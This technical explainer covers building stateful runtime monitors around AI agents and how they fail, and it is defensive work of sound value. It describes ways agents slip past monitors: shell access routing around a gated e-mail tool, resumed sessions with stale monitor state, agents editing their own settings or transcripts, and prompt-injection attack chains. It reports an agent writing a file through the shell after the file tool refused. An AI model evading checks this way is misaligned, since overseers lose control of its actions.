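# Stateful runtime monitors for AI agents: how to build them, how they fail, and what runtime verification adds

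## What a stateful monitor around an agent loop is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A stateful runtime monitor is a second program, outside the agent, that follows those actions during the run, keeps a record of what has happened, and can block an action, suspend the agent or restart it. It is called "stateful" because its decisions can depend on that record. It can allow an action and later block an identical one because of something the agent did in between, whereas a plain filter evaluates each action on its own and always gives the same result for the same action.

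The idea is older than language models. In the 1970s, computer security researchers developed the reference monitor, an access checker that every request in a system has to pass. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) both cite Anderson's 1972 work on it as the model for their monitors. Runtime verification, a branch of formal methods named after a 2001 workshop, checks a running program against a precise written specification. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* divides that job into specifying the behaviour, generating a monitor from the specification, and connecting the monitor to the system. In run-time assurance, which comes from aviation and control engineering, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one nears a limit.

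Separate monitoring became pressing as agents began to run for hours. A person can read and approve five actions, but few people will check the two-hundredth as carefully as the first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message.

The running example is a customer-support agent at an online shop. It has four tools, which let it read a customer's record, fetch a web page, send an e-mail and issue a refund.

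### The agent loop

The model in such an agent does none of these things itself. It produces text, and the software around it acts on that text in a cycle, the agent loop. In Bolin's description it runs roughly like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the user's newest message.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments.
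3. If the model has returned a tool call, the software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. When the model returns a message with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the user gets the reply.

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The model first requests the customer's record, and the software reads it and adds the contents to the prompt. The model then requests a 40-dollar refund, and the software pays it and adds the confirmation to the prompt. The model has nothing more to request, so it writes the reply. The exchange takes three model calls and two tool calls.

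LangChain, which makes software for building agents, estimates in its post *Agent Middleware* (2025) that "probably 100s" of frameworks share this core. A monitor can therefore attach at much the same places in most of them.

The monitor also needs its own memory because the model's record of the run is limited to the prompt, which has a maximum length. When a long run approaches that limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its agent toolkit's documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step. A rule that the user typed at the start, such as "never e-mail anyone outside the company", can disappear. Code that a developer attaches to the loop runs in a separate process and doesn't depend on the summary.

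### Where outside software can step in

Other software can observe or intervene at four points in each turn of the loop. Google Cloud's *Callbacks*, a documentation page for developers of conversational agents, describes a function for each point and what that function can change.

| Point in the loop | What the outside software has in hand | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The prompt about to go out | Edit the prompt, or skip the call and supply a response in the model's place |
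| After the model call | The model's message and any tool calls in it | Replace the response |
| Before a tool runs | The tool's name and arguments | Change the arguments, or skip the tool and return a substitute result |
| After a tool returns | The result | Edit or replace the result before it reaches the model |

All four points have uses. A developer might strip card numbers out of a prompt before the model call, or use a scanner to check a returned web page for instructions aimed at the agent. But the point before a tool runs matters most for controlling what the agent does to the world, because the exact action is known and hasn't happened yet. By the time the refund tool returns, the money has gone, and the outside software can only change the information the model receives about it.

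An attempt is an action the agent requests, and an effect is the change in the world after the software carries out that action. A gate is a point between the two where the software holds the action until the monitor returns a verdict of allow, deny, or undecided.

Code that runs before a tool call is a gate only if the agent waits for its decision. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can register a function to run before a tool call. By default the agent waits for this function, which can return allow, deny, ask (put the question to the user) or defer (end the turn so that the application can resume the call later). If the developer makes the function asynchronous, the agent carries on at once, and the function can write a log entry but can't stop anything. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, makes the same distinction between "decision events", which hold an operation back,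 and "observation events", which only report it, and a message labelled "before" may be either kind.

A monitor works from the trace, the ordered record of events in one run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace as user messages, the model's messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Ferrando adds that a blocked request belongs in the audit record, since the agent did make it, but not in the list of completed effects. Whether a spending limit works depends on this distinction.

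### Stateless and stateful rules

Compare two limits on the support agent's refunds.

"No refund above 500 dollars" is a stateless rule because the software only compares one number in the pending call with 500. This check takes little compute and is easy to audit, but an agent can issue five refunds of 400 dollars to the same customer without breaking the rule.

A limit of 500 dollars in refunds per customer per day closes that gap, but enforcing it requires a running total for each customer and each day. If a customer has already received 300 dollars since midnight, a request for 250 more exceeds the limit, but the same request the next morning is fine.

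Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor to see which attacks it would flag. They divide policies more finely. "Action-local" policies depend only on the current call. "Relational" policies depend on data from earlier in the trace, such as where the payee of a transfer came from. "Metric" policies limit how far back an earlier event still counts, which is roughly what "per day" does in the refund limit. They also name a class that such monitors can't enforce, which is policies about the meaning of free text. A rule that the support agent must never be rude to a customer is one example.

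### The monitor as a state machine

Ferrando gives a compact definition that covers both refund rules. A monitor is a tuple

$$M = \langle Q, q^0, \Sigma, V, \delta, \lambda \rangle$$

where $Q$ is a set of states, $q^0$ is the starting state, $\Sigma$ is the set of events the monitor can receive, and $V$ is the set of verdicts it can return. The update rule $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ takes the current state and a new event and yields the next state. The function $\lambda$ assigns each state a verdict, or no verdict. When an event $\sigma$ arrives, the monitor moves from $q$ to $q' = \delta(q, \sigma)$ and returns $\lambda(q')$.

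For the daily refund limit, a state is a table of totals, one entry per customer and date. The starting state is the empty table. A refund of $x$ dollars adds $x$ to the right entry, and every other event leaves the table alone. The verdict is deny if any entry exceeds 500 and allow otherwise. (There is no need for the number of possible states to be small, or even finite. The monitor only ever has to store the one it is in.)

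A gate needs one further step because it has to check a refund before it happens. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the procedure as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The software suspends the tool call and computes the state that would follow if the call went ahead. If the verdict on this candidate state is to block, the software discards it, keeps the old state and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise, it runs the tool and the candidate becomes the current state.

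Suppose the customer's total is 300 and the agent requests a refund of 250. The candidate total is 550, so the gate blocks the refund and the total stays at 300. A later request for 200 brings the total to exactly 500 and is allowed. If the monitor had counted the blocked attempt, its total would be 550, and it would deny every further refund to that customer until midnight, although the shop had paid out only 300. Ferrando points out that a monitor that stays in violation after a blocked request correctly records what the agent tried to do. However, its later refusals are not evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

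### The support agent's policy

The refund limit adds up one kind of event. The main policy for the support agent involves several kinds, and their order matters: *after the agent has read a customer record, no e-mail goes to an outside address unless a person has approved that recipient since the last read.*

The worry is that the agent will leak customer records. It reads those records and also fetches web pages written by strangers. One of those pages may contain an instruction to mail a record to some address (an attack known as prompt injection), or the model may mistakenly send a record to the wrong person.

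The monitor's state has two parts: whether the agent has read any record in this run, and the set of outside addresses that a person has approved since the last read. At the start the answer is no and the set is empty. Reading a record changes the answer to yes and empties the set. An approval adds one address. Fetching pages, issuing refunds and sending e-mail change nothing. When the agent requests an e-mail to an outside address, the gate blocks it if the agent has read a record and the address isn't in the set. (To fit the definition exactly, add a "violated" state whose verdict is deny. The forbidden e-mail would lead there, and the gate discards that step when it blocks the e-mail.)

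Here is a short trace, with a courier company's address as the outside recipient.

| Event | Record read? | Approved since last read | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests e-mail to courier | No | None | Allow |
| Agent reads record of customer A | Yes | None | Allow |
| Person approves courier | Yes | Courier | (no action to judge) |
| Agent requests e-mail to courier | Yes | Courier | Allow |
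| Agent reads record of customer B | Yes | None | Allow |
| Agent requests e-mail to courier | Yes | None | Deny |

The agent asks three times to write to the same courier and gets two different answers. The final request alone doesn't reveal the violation, which depends on an earlier read of customer B's record and the lack of an approval after it. The read alone doesn't reveal it either, because reading records is the agent's job.

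Sistla and colleagues give an even starker example, involving agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs exactly the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second. Attackers exploit this dependence on earlier actions. Kekatos and colleagues used STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that each lead through ordinary-looking calls to a harmful final one, and they cite success rates above 90 percent for attacks of this type.

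The support agent's policy is cruder than the one in *Tether*, which attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes the label on when the agent copies the file. The support monitor doesn't track where the contents of a record go. If the agent has already opened a record, the monitor will stop an e-mail that only asks the courier for a delivery date and contains no customer data. Replies to customers at their outside addresses need approval too. These approvals take staff time, but the monitor is simple enough that its whole state fits on one line.

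A person has to send the approval to the monitor through a channel the model can't write to. Ferrando writes that a model's statement that an action is approved "is not approval evidence".

### Reporting a violation and preventing one

A state machine used for runtime verification reads the trace and reports that the agent has broken the policy. The same state machine used for runtime enforcement changes or stops the execution so that the agent doesn't break it. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) treats enforcement as harder because the monitor has to act before the violation is complete. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) places adaptation between the two, since an adapting monitor may let the violation happen and then start a remedy.

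If the support agent mails a customer's details to a stranger, verification lets someone find this in a log the next day. Adaptation might lock the agent's mail account a second after the message leaves. Only enforcement keeps the message from leaving. This distinction matters when reading published results. Kekatos and colleagues worked entirely on recordings, so their figures count the runs in which a monitor would have raised an alarm. They don't show how a live agent would behave once a monitor started blocking it. Sistla and colleagues built an enforcement system, which commits a command's changes only if the policy permits them.

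An enforcing monitor can do more than block a single call. When it denies a call in Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. A pause suspends the whole run, for instance while a person checks the recipient's address. A reset restarts the agent from an earlier or empty state, such as just before it fetched the page with the planted instruction. A rollback restores the environment, for example by reversing a refund.

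A reset clears the model's prompt, while a rollback reverses the agent's actions. Clearing the support agent's prompt doesn't recover a refund it has already issued. Reversing the refund leaves the planted instruction in the prompt, where it can cause another refund. A rollback also can't recall an e-mail that a stranger has already opened.

Ferrando warns against resetting the monitor after each rejection as a general fix, since that can erase approvals, withdrawals of approval and other history that safety still depends on. A restart can also erase this history. Anthropic's toolkit can resume an old session with its full context, including files the agent had read. If the support agent resumes this way while its monitor starts from the empty state, the customer's record is still in the prompt but the monitor's state doesn't show that the agent read it, so the monitor allows the next e-mail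 to an outside address.

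## Where to attach the monitor so that no action avoids it

A monitor can enforce a refund limit only on the refunds that reach it. If the support agent has another way to pay customers that bypasses the monitor, the monitor's running total will be too low and the agent can exceed the limit, even if the rule is correct. So a developer needs to decide where to attach the monitor, and check what could bypass it, before working out the details of the policy.

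### Anderson's criteria and complete mediation

The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took the main threat to be a malicious user with a legitimate account, who writes a program to reach other people's data. The proposed defence was the reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. Anderson put three requirements on the hardware and software that do the checking:

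- Always invoked: no program can reach a resource without the check.
- Tamper-proof: the programs under control can't alter the check.
- Verifiable: the mechanism is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The check must always run. If a system suspends it for some group of programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security mechanism, so they too have to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. GCOS III, a commercial operating system, failed this requirement. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, including when it handled input and output for a user. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

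*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder also want designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the permission since.

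For the support agent, complete mediation covers reading customer records as well as sending e-mails and issuing refunds, because the e-mail policy depends on whether the agent has read a record. If a read bypasses the monitor, the state stays at "no record read", and the monitor checks the next e-mail to an outside address but wrongly allows it. A stateless filter on recipients doesn't have this weakness, so a stateful monitor needs wider coverage than a stateless one.

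The warning about remembered checks applies to the monitor's set of approved addresses. If a person withdraws approval for the courier, something has to delete the courier's address from the set. If a session resumes with the customer's record in the prompt but an empty monitor state, complete mediation has failed during recovery.

The monitor is tamper-proof only if the agent can't write to its code, policy, stored state or approval channel. Running the monitor as a separate process isn't enough if both processes belong to the same user account and the agent can edit that user's files.

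Saltzer and Schroeder also say that access should rest on explicit permission, with refusal as the default, which matters once people start adding tools. Suppose a colleague gives the support agent a new tool for issuing store credit and forgets to tell whoever maintains the monitor. If the monitor denies unknown tools, it will refuse the first call and someone will report the problem that day, but if it allows them, the agent will be able to issue store credit outside the refund limit, possibly for months, because nothing appears to be broken.

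### Five places for the monitor

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define the execution boundary as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. Actions have fewer ways around a monitor placed closer to this boundary, but the monitor also tends to have less context, because a network connection carries much less information about the agent's purpose than the conversation does.

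| Placement | Information available to it | What can go around it | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Whatever is in the prompt, but no separate program does any checking | The model, by mistake or because of injected text | The rule's tokens in every model call |
| Callback in the agent framework | Tool name, arguments, result, session | Tools without a callback; anything a program does once a tool has started it | A function call per action, and new code for each framework |
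| Proxy in front of the tools | Every call and result on its route | Any route that doesn't pass through the proxy | A separate service and a short delay per call |
| Host's input and output layer | File writes, network connections and new processes, from any program on the machine | Misuse of a permitted connection; actions that remote services carry out | A sandbox to maintain, and low-level events to interpret |
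| Broker that alone holds the credentials | The exact operation, its target and its parameters | Credentials left elsewhere; effects that need no credential | A service that must be running whenever the agent acts, plus issuing and revoking credentials |

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades common agent defences against Anderson's three criteria and finds that prompt instructions fail all of them. The model may not follow a rule in its prompt, text from an untrusted web page in the same input can override the rule, and nobody can inspect a neural network to establish what effect the rule will have. Although the prompt can't serve as the gate, it's still sensible to put the rule there, because a model that has been given it will probably make fewer requests that the gate must refuse.

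A callback has the best view of the run. Li and colleagues grade callbacks that intercept tool calls as non-bypassable, tamper-proof and partly verifiable. They add a large qualification, that an external check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. A callback on a tool that runs commands receives the command as text and has to predict from it what a program will do after it starts.

The proxy is a separate program between the agent and its tools. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor for this boundary that checks every call before it runs and every result before it reaches the model. It applies fixed rules without consulting a model, and a policy check takes less than a millisecond, so no call needs to go unchecked to save time. The design assumes that the agent acts on the world only through tool calls. A shell, the tool that lets an agent run commands on a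 computer, breaks this assumption because a program started by a tool call can then act without making further tool calls.

The host layer doesn't depend on which tool the agent chose, so it is good for closing routes around the monitor. Some systems, such as Kairos, hold effects back there, and Li and colleagues give host sandboxes full marks on all three criteria. But the host layer is poor at deciding whether the support agent may send a particular e-mail, because an encrypted connection to the mail server looks much the same whether the message is for a colleague or a stranger, and nothing at this level corresponds to "customer record".

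Credential brokers work differently, by taking away the agent's ability to act alone. In the design of He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, the agent holds no standing credentials for changing anything. They built it for cloud infrastructure, but a refund would go roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes a refund of 40 dollars to customer A.
2. An approval service checks the proposal and signs a certificate that names the operation, the target and the amount.
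3. The broker checks the signature and compares the request with the certificate. It also confirms that the certificate hasn't expired, that nobody has revoked it or changed the policy, that the customer's account hasn't changed in a way that matters, and that nobody has used the certificate before.
4. The broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to this refund, calls the payment service itself and signs a record of the outcome.

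If the broker can't reach the service that lists revocations, it blocks the refund. If the broker crashes when the payment may already have gone out, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent needs a new approval to try again. This is less convenient but prevents a double payment. Wu and colleagues tested a similar single-use grant in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem it, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial.

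All of this works only if the payment service rejects every identity except the broker and the sessions it issues. If an old password in a configuration file still works, the agent can use it to bypass the broker. The broker also cannot control actions that need no credential, such as a request to a public website.

### A checked e-mail tool and an unchecked shell

Suppose the shop puts a proxy in front of send_email and enforces the e-mail policy there. Later it gives the agent a shell for analysing order files, and the shell has network access.

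The agent reads customer A's record and asks to e-mail a stranger, and the proxy denies the request. The agent then uses the shell to run a program that opens its own connection to an outside server and sends the record. The proxy receives no request, so it returns no verdict.

The proxy is unaltered, so it is still tamper-proof, and its code is as easy to verify as before. But it no longer meets the requirement that the check always run. By Anderson's reasoning, the shell and every program it can start are now part of the security mechanism, and nobody is going to verify all of those.

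A network rule at the host layer would fix this leak by refusing all outgoing connections from the shell's processes except those to the proxy. Anything the shell sends out would then either pass through the gate or fail. A callback on the shell isn't enough, because it can check only the command's text. A broker that holds the mail password would keep the shell out of the company's mail service, but it wouldn't stop this leak, because connecting to a stranger's server requires no company password.

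If the shell must also reach internal services, the broker is also needed, and it must run under its own user account or on its own machine. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Developers often keep secret keys in those variables.

One gap remains, in the stateful part of the policy. Li and colleagues also found that pages an agent had fetched were still in its session files after the task ended, in 15 of 15 runs. Customer records could remain there too. If the shell can open yesterday's session file, the agent can get customer data without calling the record tool. The monitor won't have recorded a read, so the next outside e-mail will pass the gate. The shop can keep such files out of the shell's reach, or it can add a crude one-line rule that counts any use of the shell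 as reading a record.

The easiest fix may be to remove the agent's shell access. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires, and a support agent that answers questions about parcels probably doesn't need a shell.

If a monitor needs to be attached in several places, each place shouldn't keep its own history of the run, because the histories will diverge. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that one component make each decision using the full state of the session, and that controls on the network, identities, machines and data enforce it. An action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it confirms. In a reference implementation, the deciding component took single-digit microseconds per decision. But Tallam argues for the design's guarantees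 without formally proving them, and the full system hasn't been tested on a live agent benchmark.

### An audit of three coding agents

*Ring-0 by Default* provides the best evidence on how agent products compare with operating systems. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents. They found that 11 had a counterpart with essentially the same semantics and 65 had none. Most of these verdicts come from documentation and argument, but the team checked 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched the earlier verdict for 16 mechanisms, showed that seven needed a more precise description, and changed the verdict for two.

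Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which shows whether the surrounding software blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In others a real model, the same one for all three products, decided what to do. The products have several permission modes, including an "edits" mode and a more permissive "bypass" mode. The scripted results that bear most on monitors are these:

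| Behaviour | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses to write outside the project folder (bypass mode) | No | No | Yes |
| Shell can make the same write (bypass mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in fetch tool checks for internal addresses | Yes | Has no such tool | Yes |
| Shell can reach an internal address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can write to its own settings file | In bypass | In bypass | In bypass and edits |
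| Resumed session accepts a forged record as a user message | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each check is attached to an individual tool, so an agent can often avoid it by using another tool to do the same thing. This is harder in the stricter modes, where Codex CLI applies a sandbox in the operating system's kernel and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

An agent can get around a check even without an attacker, just by trying to finish its task. In the runs with a real model, the task called for a file outside the project folder. Under Gemini CLI, the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A support agent that gets a refusal from send_email may likewise try whatever else is available.

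In all 45 runs, sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts) could write outside the folder if and only if their parent could. In Claude Code, the command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. A monitor that stops tracking a task after that report will miss whatever the process does next.

Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, so a monitor shouldn't use the agent's transcript as its trace. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. To enforce the support agent's daily refund limit, the monitor therefore needs a clock that neither the agent nor its tools can set.

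The audit covers only one version of each product, with one model, in runs without a person at the keyboard. Each test was run five times, and even a result of five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate of 57 percent. The writable settings file is only a possible opening, because the team didn't establish that the products adopt the change. Li and colleagues report no attack success rates, so the audit shows where paths exist but not how often attackers would get through them.

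### Why a small checker can be verified

The e-mail policy is simple enough to verify by hand. For any one outside address, the monitor tracks whether the agent has read a record and whether a person has approved the address since the last read, which gives four possible states. Each event is one of four kinds: a read, an approval of this address, a request to e-mail it, or anything else. A reviewer therefore has 16 combinations of state and event to check.

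In each combination, the new state and the verdict must be what the policy prescribes. After a read, for example, the first fact must be yes and the second no. Both facts are correct at the start of a run, and if all 16 combinations pass, every event keeps the facts correct. By induction, they are correct after a trace of any length. The same reasoning applies to every other address, so 16 checks cover an unlimited number of possible runs.

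The code around the rule, which may well be longer than the rule itself, needs the same scrutiny. It has to find every recipient, including those in the copy fields, and decide which addresses count as outside. A proof about the checker also doesn't establish complete mediation, meaning that every action reaches the checker. Wu and colleagues write that complete mediation is a property of the deployment, which no decision mechanism can establish for itself. The theorem on what monitors can prevent assumes it.

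A language model used as the monitor can't be checked exhaustively like the 16 combinations, even if it is deterministic and always gives the same answer to the same input. Its input is free text of almost any length, and a question such as "does this action look harmful?" has no exact specification to compare the answers with, so the model can only be tested. If it catches all 300 attacks in a random test sample, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses less than 1 percent of attacks of that kind, but a real attacker won't choose from the same sample. Anderson made a similar point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers for the Air Force, noting that if a team fails to get in, the security of the system is still unknown.

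Another difficulty is that the model's input includes text the agent wrote. Li and colleagues examined the model-based permission monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and both received the text of the action under review. Codex CLI's monitor also received the agent's own justification and stored its verdict in a file the agent could write to. The team didn't try to craft text that would win approval for a harmful action, so how easily that works is an open question. Both monitors blocked the action in every case where the model's reply was malformed or missing, but only after one to three minutes of retries.

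They also use far more compute than a rule. Claude Code's monitor used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens for each action it checked, and Codex CLI's used about 6,000. At Claude Code's rate, checking 200 actions would take between 6 and 36 million input tokens. A model can judge things that no small rule can, such as the tone of a message, but the e-mail policy and the refund limit don't require such judgment.

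### Checking coverage

Before relying on the monitor, go through every way the agent can cause an effect and show that the gate operates on each one.

1. Start from the outside world. List every account through which the agent could send, pay, change or publish something, every network address its machine can reach, and all the storage it can write to. For each, list what could trigger the effect: tools, shells, sub-agents, scheduled tasks and background processes. Include tools that seem only to read. The support agent's page fetcher sends a request out in order to bring a page in, and the e-mail policy doesn't cover what that request contains.
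2. Add the events that the monitor's state depends on, such as reading a customer record or withdrawing an approval.
3. Beside each entry, write which gate handles it. If there is none, remove the agent's access or reroute it through a gate.
4. Set the monitor to deny everything. Have a script attempt each action in harmless form, such as a one-cent refund to a test account. Look for the effect at its destination, in the payment ledger or the test mailbox. Tool messages aren't reliable evidence: Li and colleagues had a tool print "deleted" for a command that the product had refused.
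5. Set the monitor to allow and run the same script. Each effect should now occur. If one doesn't, the earlier denial proved nothing, because the attempt would have failed anyway.
6. Repeat the denial test from a sub-agent, after a restart, after resuming an old session and in every permission mode. Then stop the monitor's process and try again. No effect should get through.
7. Run the whole procedure again whenever someone adds a tool, changes a credential or updates the agent software.

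## What the monitor must see and remember

The monitor can judge an action only by the information it receives, even when every action passes through a gate. The support agent's e-mail policy depends on the recipient's address, whether the agent has read a record, and any approval since that read. If any of this information never reaches the monitor, or an attacker can forge it, the monitor will return wrong verdicts even if its rule is correct.

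### From raw activity to the policy's symbols

AgenticRV, the software Ferrando wrote to connect monitors to agents, prepares a monitor's input in three steps.

1. An adapter at each boundary, such as the agent framework or a tool server, turns activity into events of one standard form. Each event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and a set of data fields. The adapter contains no policy logic.
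2. A projection selects the fields that a particular monitor may receive.
3. An abstraction translates those fields into the symbols that the monitor's policy uses.

Suppose the support agent asks to e-mail the courier. The raw event contains the recipient's address, a subject line and 300 words of text. The projection keeps the tool's name and the address. The abstraction finds that the address is outside the company and outputs one symbol, "request to e-mail the courier". It outputs nothing for a fetched web page, because pages don't affect the e-mail policy.

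Monitor $m$ has projection $\pi_m$ and abstraction $\alpha_m$. Its view of an event $e$ is $obs_m(e) = \alpha_m(\pi_m(e))$, and either function may drop the event. Its view of a whole history is the sequence of symbols that remain.

Monitors of the same run can receive different information. Ferrando's test case is an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and then sends a report to an outside address. One monitor checks that a repair follows a recent approval. It receives a few true-or-false values but not the report's text. A second monitor receives the report's text and destination but no history. A script made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, and together they stopped all six without blocking a safe one.

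One of the first monitor's two misses came from a bad input. The script had set "contains a secret" to false for a report that contained one, and the monitor correctly applied its rule to the wrong value. The second monitor caught the report because it checked the text itself.

### When two histories look the same

A projection or an abstraction can discard something the policy needs. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when this does harm. Let $H$ be the set of histories that can occur, and let $b(h)$ be the correct answer after history $h$. The view is sufficient if every pair of histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ in $H$ satisfies

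$$b(h_1) \neq b(h_2) \implies obs_m(h_1) \neq obs_m(h_2).$$

In words, two histories that need different answers must look different to the monitor. The proof is short. A monitor's answer depends only on its input, so if two such histories look the same, it returns the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Conversely, if the condition holds, each view has exactly one correct answer, and a monitor that returns it is exact. (The condition guarantees that such a monitor exists but doesn't say how to build it.)

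Suppose the shop's abstraction records an approval as a bare "approved", without the recipient:

| What happened | What the monitor receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a record, person approves the courier, agent requests e-mail to the courier | read, approved, request(courier) | Allow |
| Agent reads a record, person approves the insurer, agent requests e-mail to the courier | read, approved, request(courier) | Deny |

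No rule can separate these two rows. The monitor could prevent the leak by denying both, but then approvals would have no effect.

Ferrando tested a similar loss of information with a scenario in which a person approves a report about incident A and the agent then sends one about incident B. The test had eight report requests, six of them unsafe. When the monitors received the incident's identifier, they blocked all six and allowed the two legitimate reports. When the identifier was erased, one unsafe report went out. In another configuration, the monitor received events only from the tool server, so it did not receive the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

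Filtering can also change what a time limit means. The repair monitor accepts an approval only if it is at most six steps back, and counts each event it receives as one step. Suppose the shop adopts the same limit for e-mail. A person approves the courier, the agent fetches seven web pages, and then it requests the e-mail. The approval is eight steps back, so the monitor denies the request. Later a developer notices that page fetches don't matter to the e-mail policy and filters them out to save time. In the same run, the approval is now one step back, and the monitor allows the e-mail.

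The developer has loosened the policy without editing the rule, so anyone who changes a filter has to check the condition again. If the shop means "within ten minutes", the monitor needs timestamps. Events can also go missing by accident, and AgenticRV then marks the monitor as out of sync instead of letting it continue from an outdated state.

### A replay of recorded attacks

Existing recordings of agent runs often lack the information that a stateful policy needs. The best evidence is the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, which fed recordings to MonPoly, an existing monitor for formulas about the order, timing and data of past events. The study used the STAC attack chains and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in e-mails, files or web pages is meant to divert an agent from the user's task.

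The team wrote five general rules. Each one requires an earlier approval for a class of risky action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking;
- removing a protection, such as unlocking a door or disabling an alarm;
- committing money;
- sending data out, by e-mail, upload or sharing;
- changing a device or a configuration.

The abstraction turns tool calls into events by matching keywords in the tool's name. In one STAC chain, the agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The first two calls produce no event, the third counts as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. MonPoly raises no alarm because the approval comes before the destructive action. In another chain, the agent exports data without any approval, and MonPoly flags it.

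Keyword matching is fragile. The list of approval words originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "slack". Every call to invite_user_to_slack therefore counted as an approval and suppressed all later alarms in that run. After the fix, the detection rate in AgentDojo's Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

The main results, with AgentDojo's figures for runs of the model GPT-4o, are these:

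| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Two other monitoring programs, one formally verified, flagged the same number of STAC chains. The tools therefore apply the rules the same way, but this doesn't show that the rules are good. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 48.4 to 91.7 percent of successful attacks and 16.7 to 34.8 percent of harmless runs.

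A gate with these rules would interrupt almost three in ten harmless runs, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for choosing runs that a person should review. False alarms were most common in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because moving money is a banking assistant's ordinary job. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5 percent of attacks and 11.1 percent of harmless runs.

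The team also measured how early the first alarm came:

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When an alarm in AgentDojo came before the harmful call, the median lead was one tool call. A gate can still block the harmful call if the alarm comes at that call, but that is too late for a monitor that only observes. The early alarms may also be less useful than they look, because the rules respond to any payment or e-mail, so some probably came from a legitimate step in the user's task before the attack had begun.

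Rules of this kind work poorly on a third collection, R-Judge, where they flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, which the rules can't detect from a tool's name.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the recordings rather than the logic. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, because the user sends one message and the agent then works alone until it finishes. Every payment in these recordings is therefore "a payment without an earlier approval", so a plain list of risky tool names would return the same verdicts.

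STAC has several user messages per chain, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. None of the three collections records real times, so the team couldn't use them to test a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

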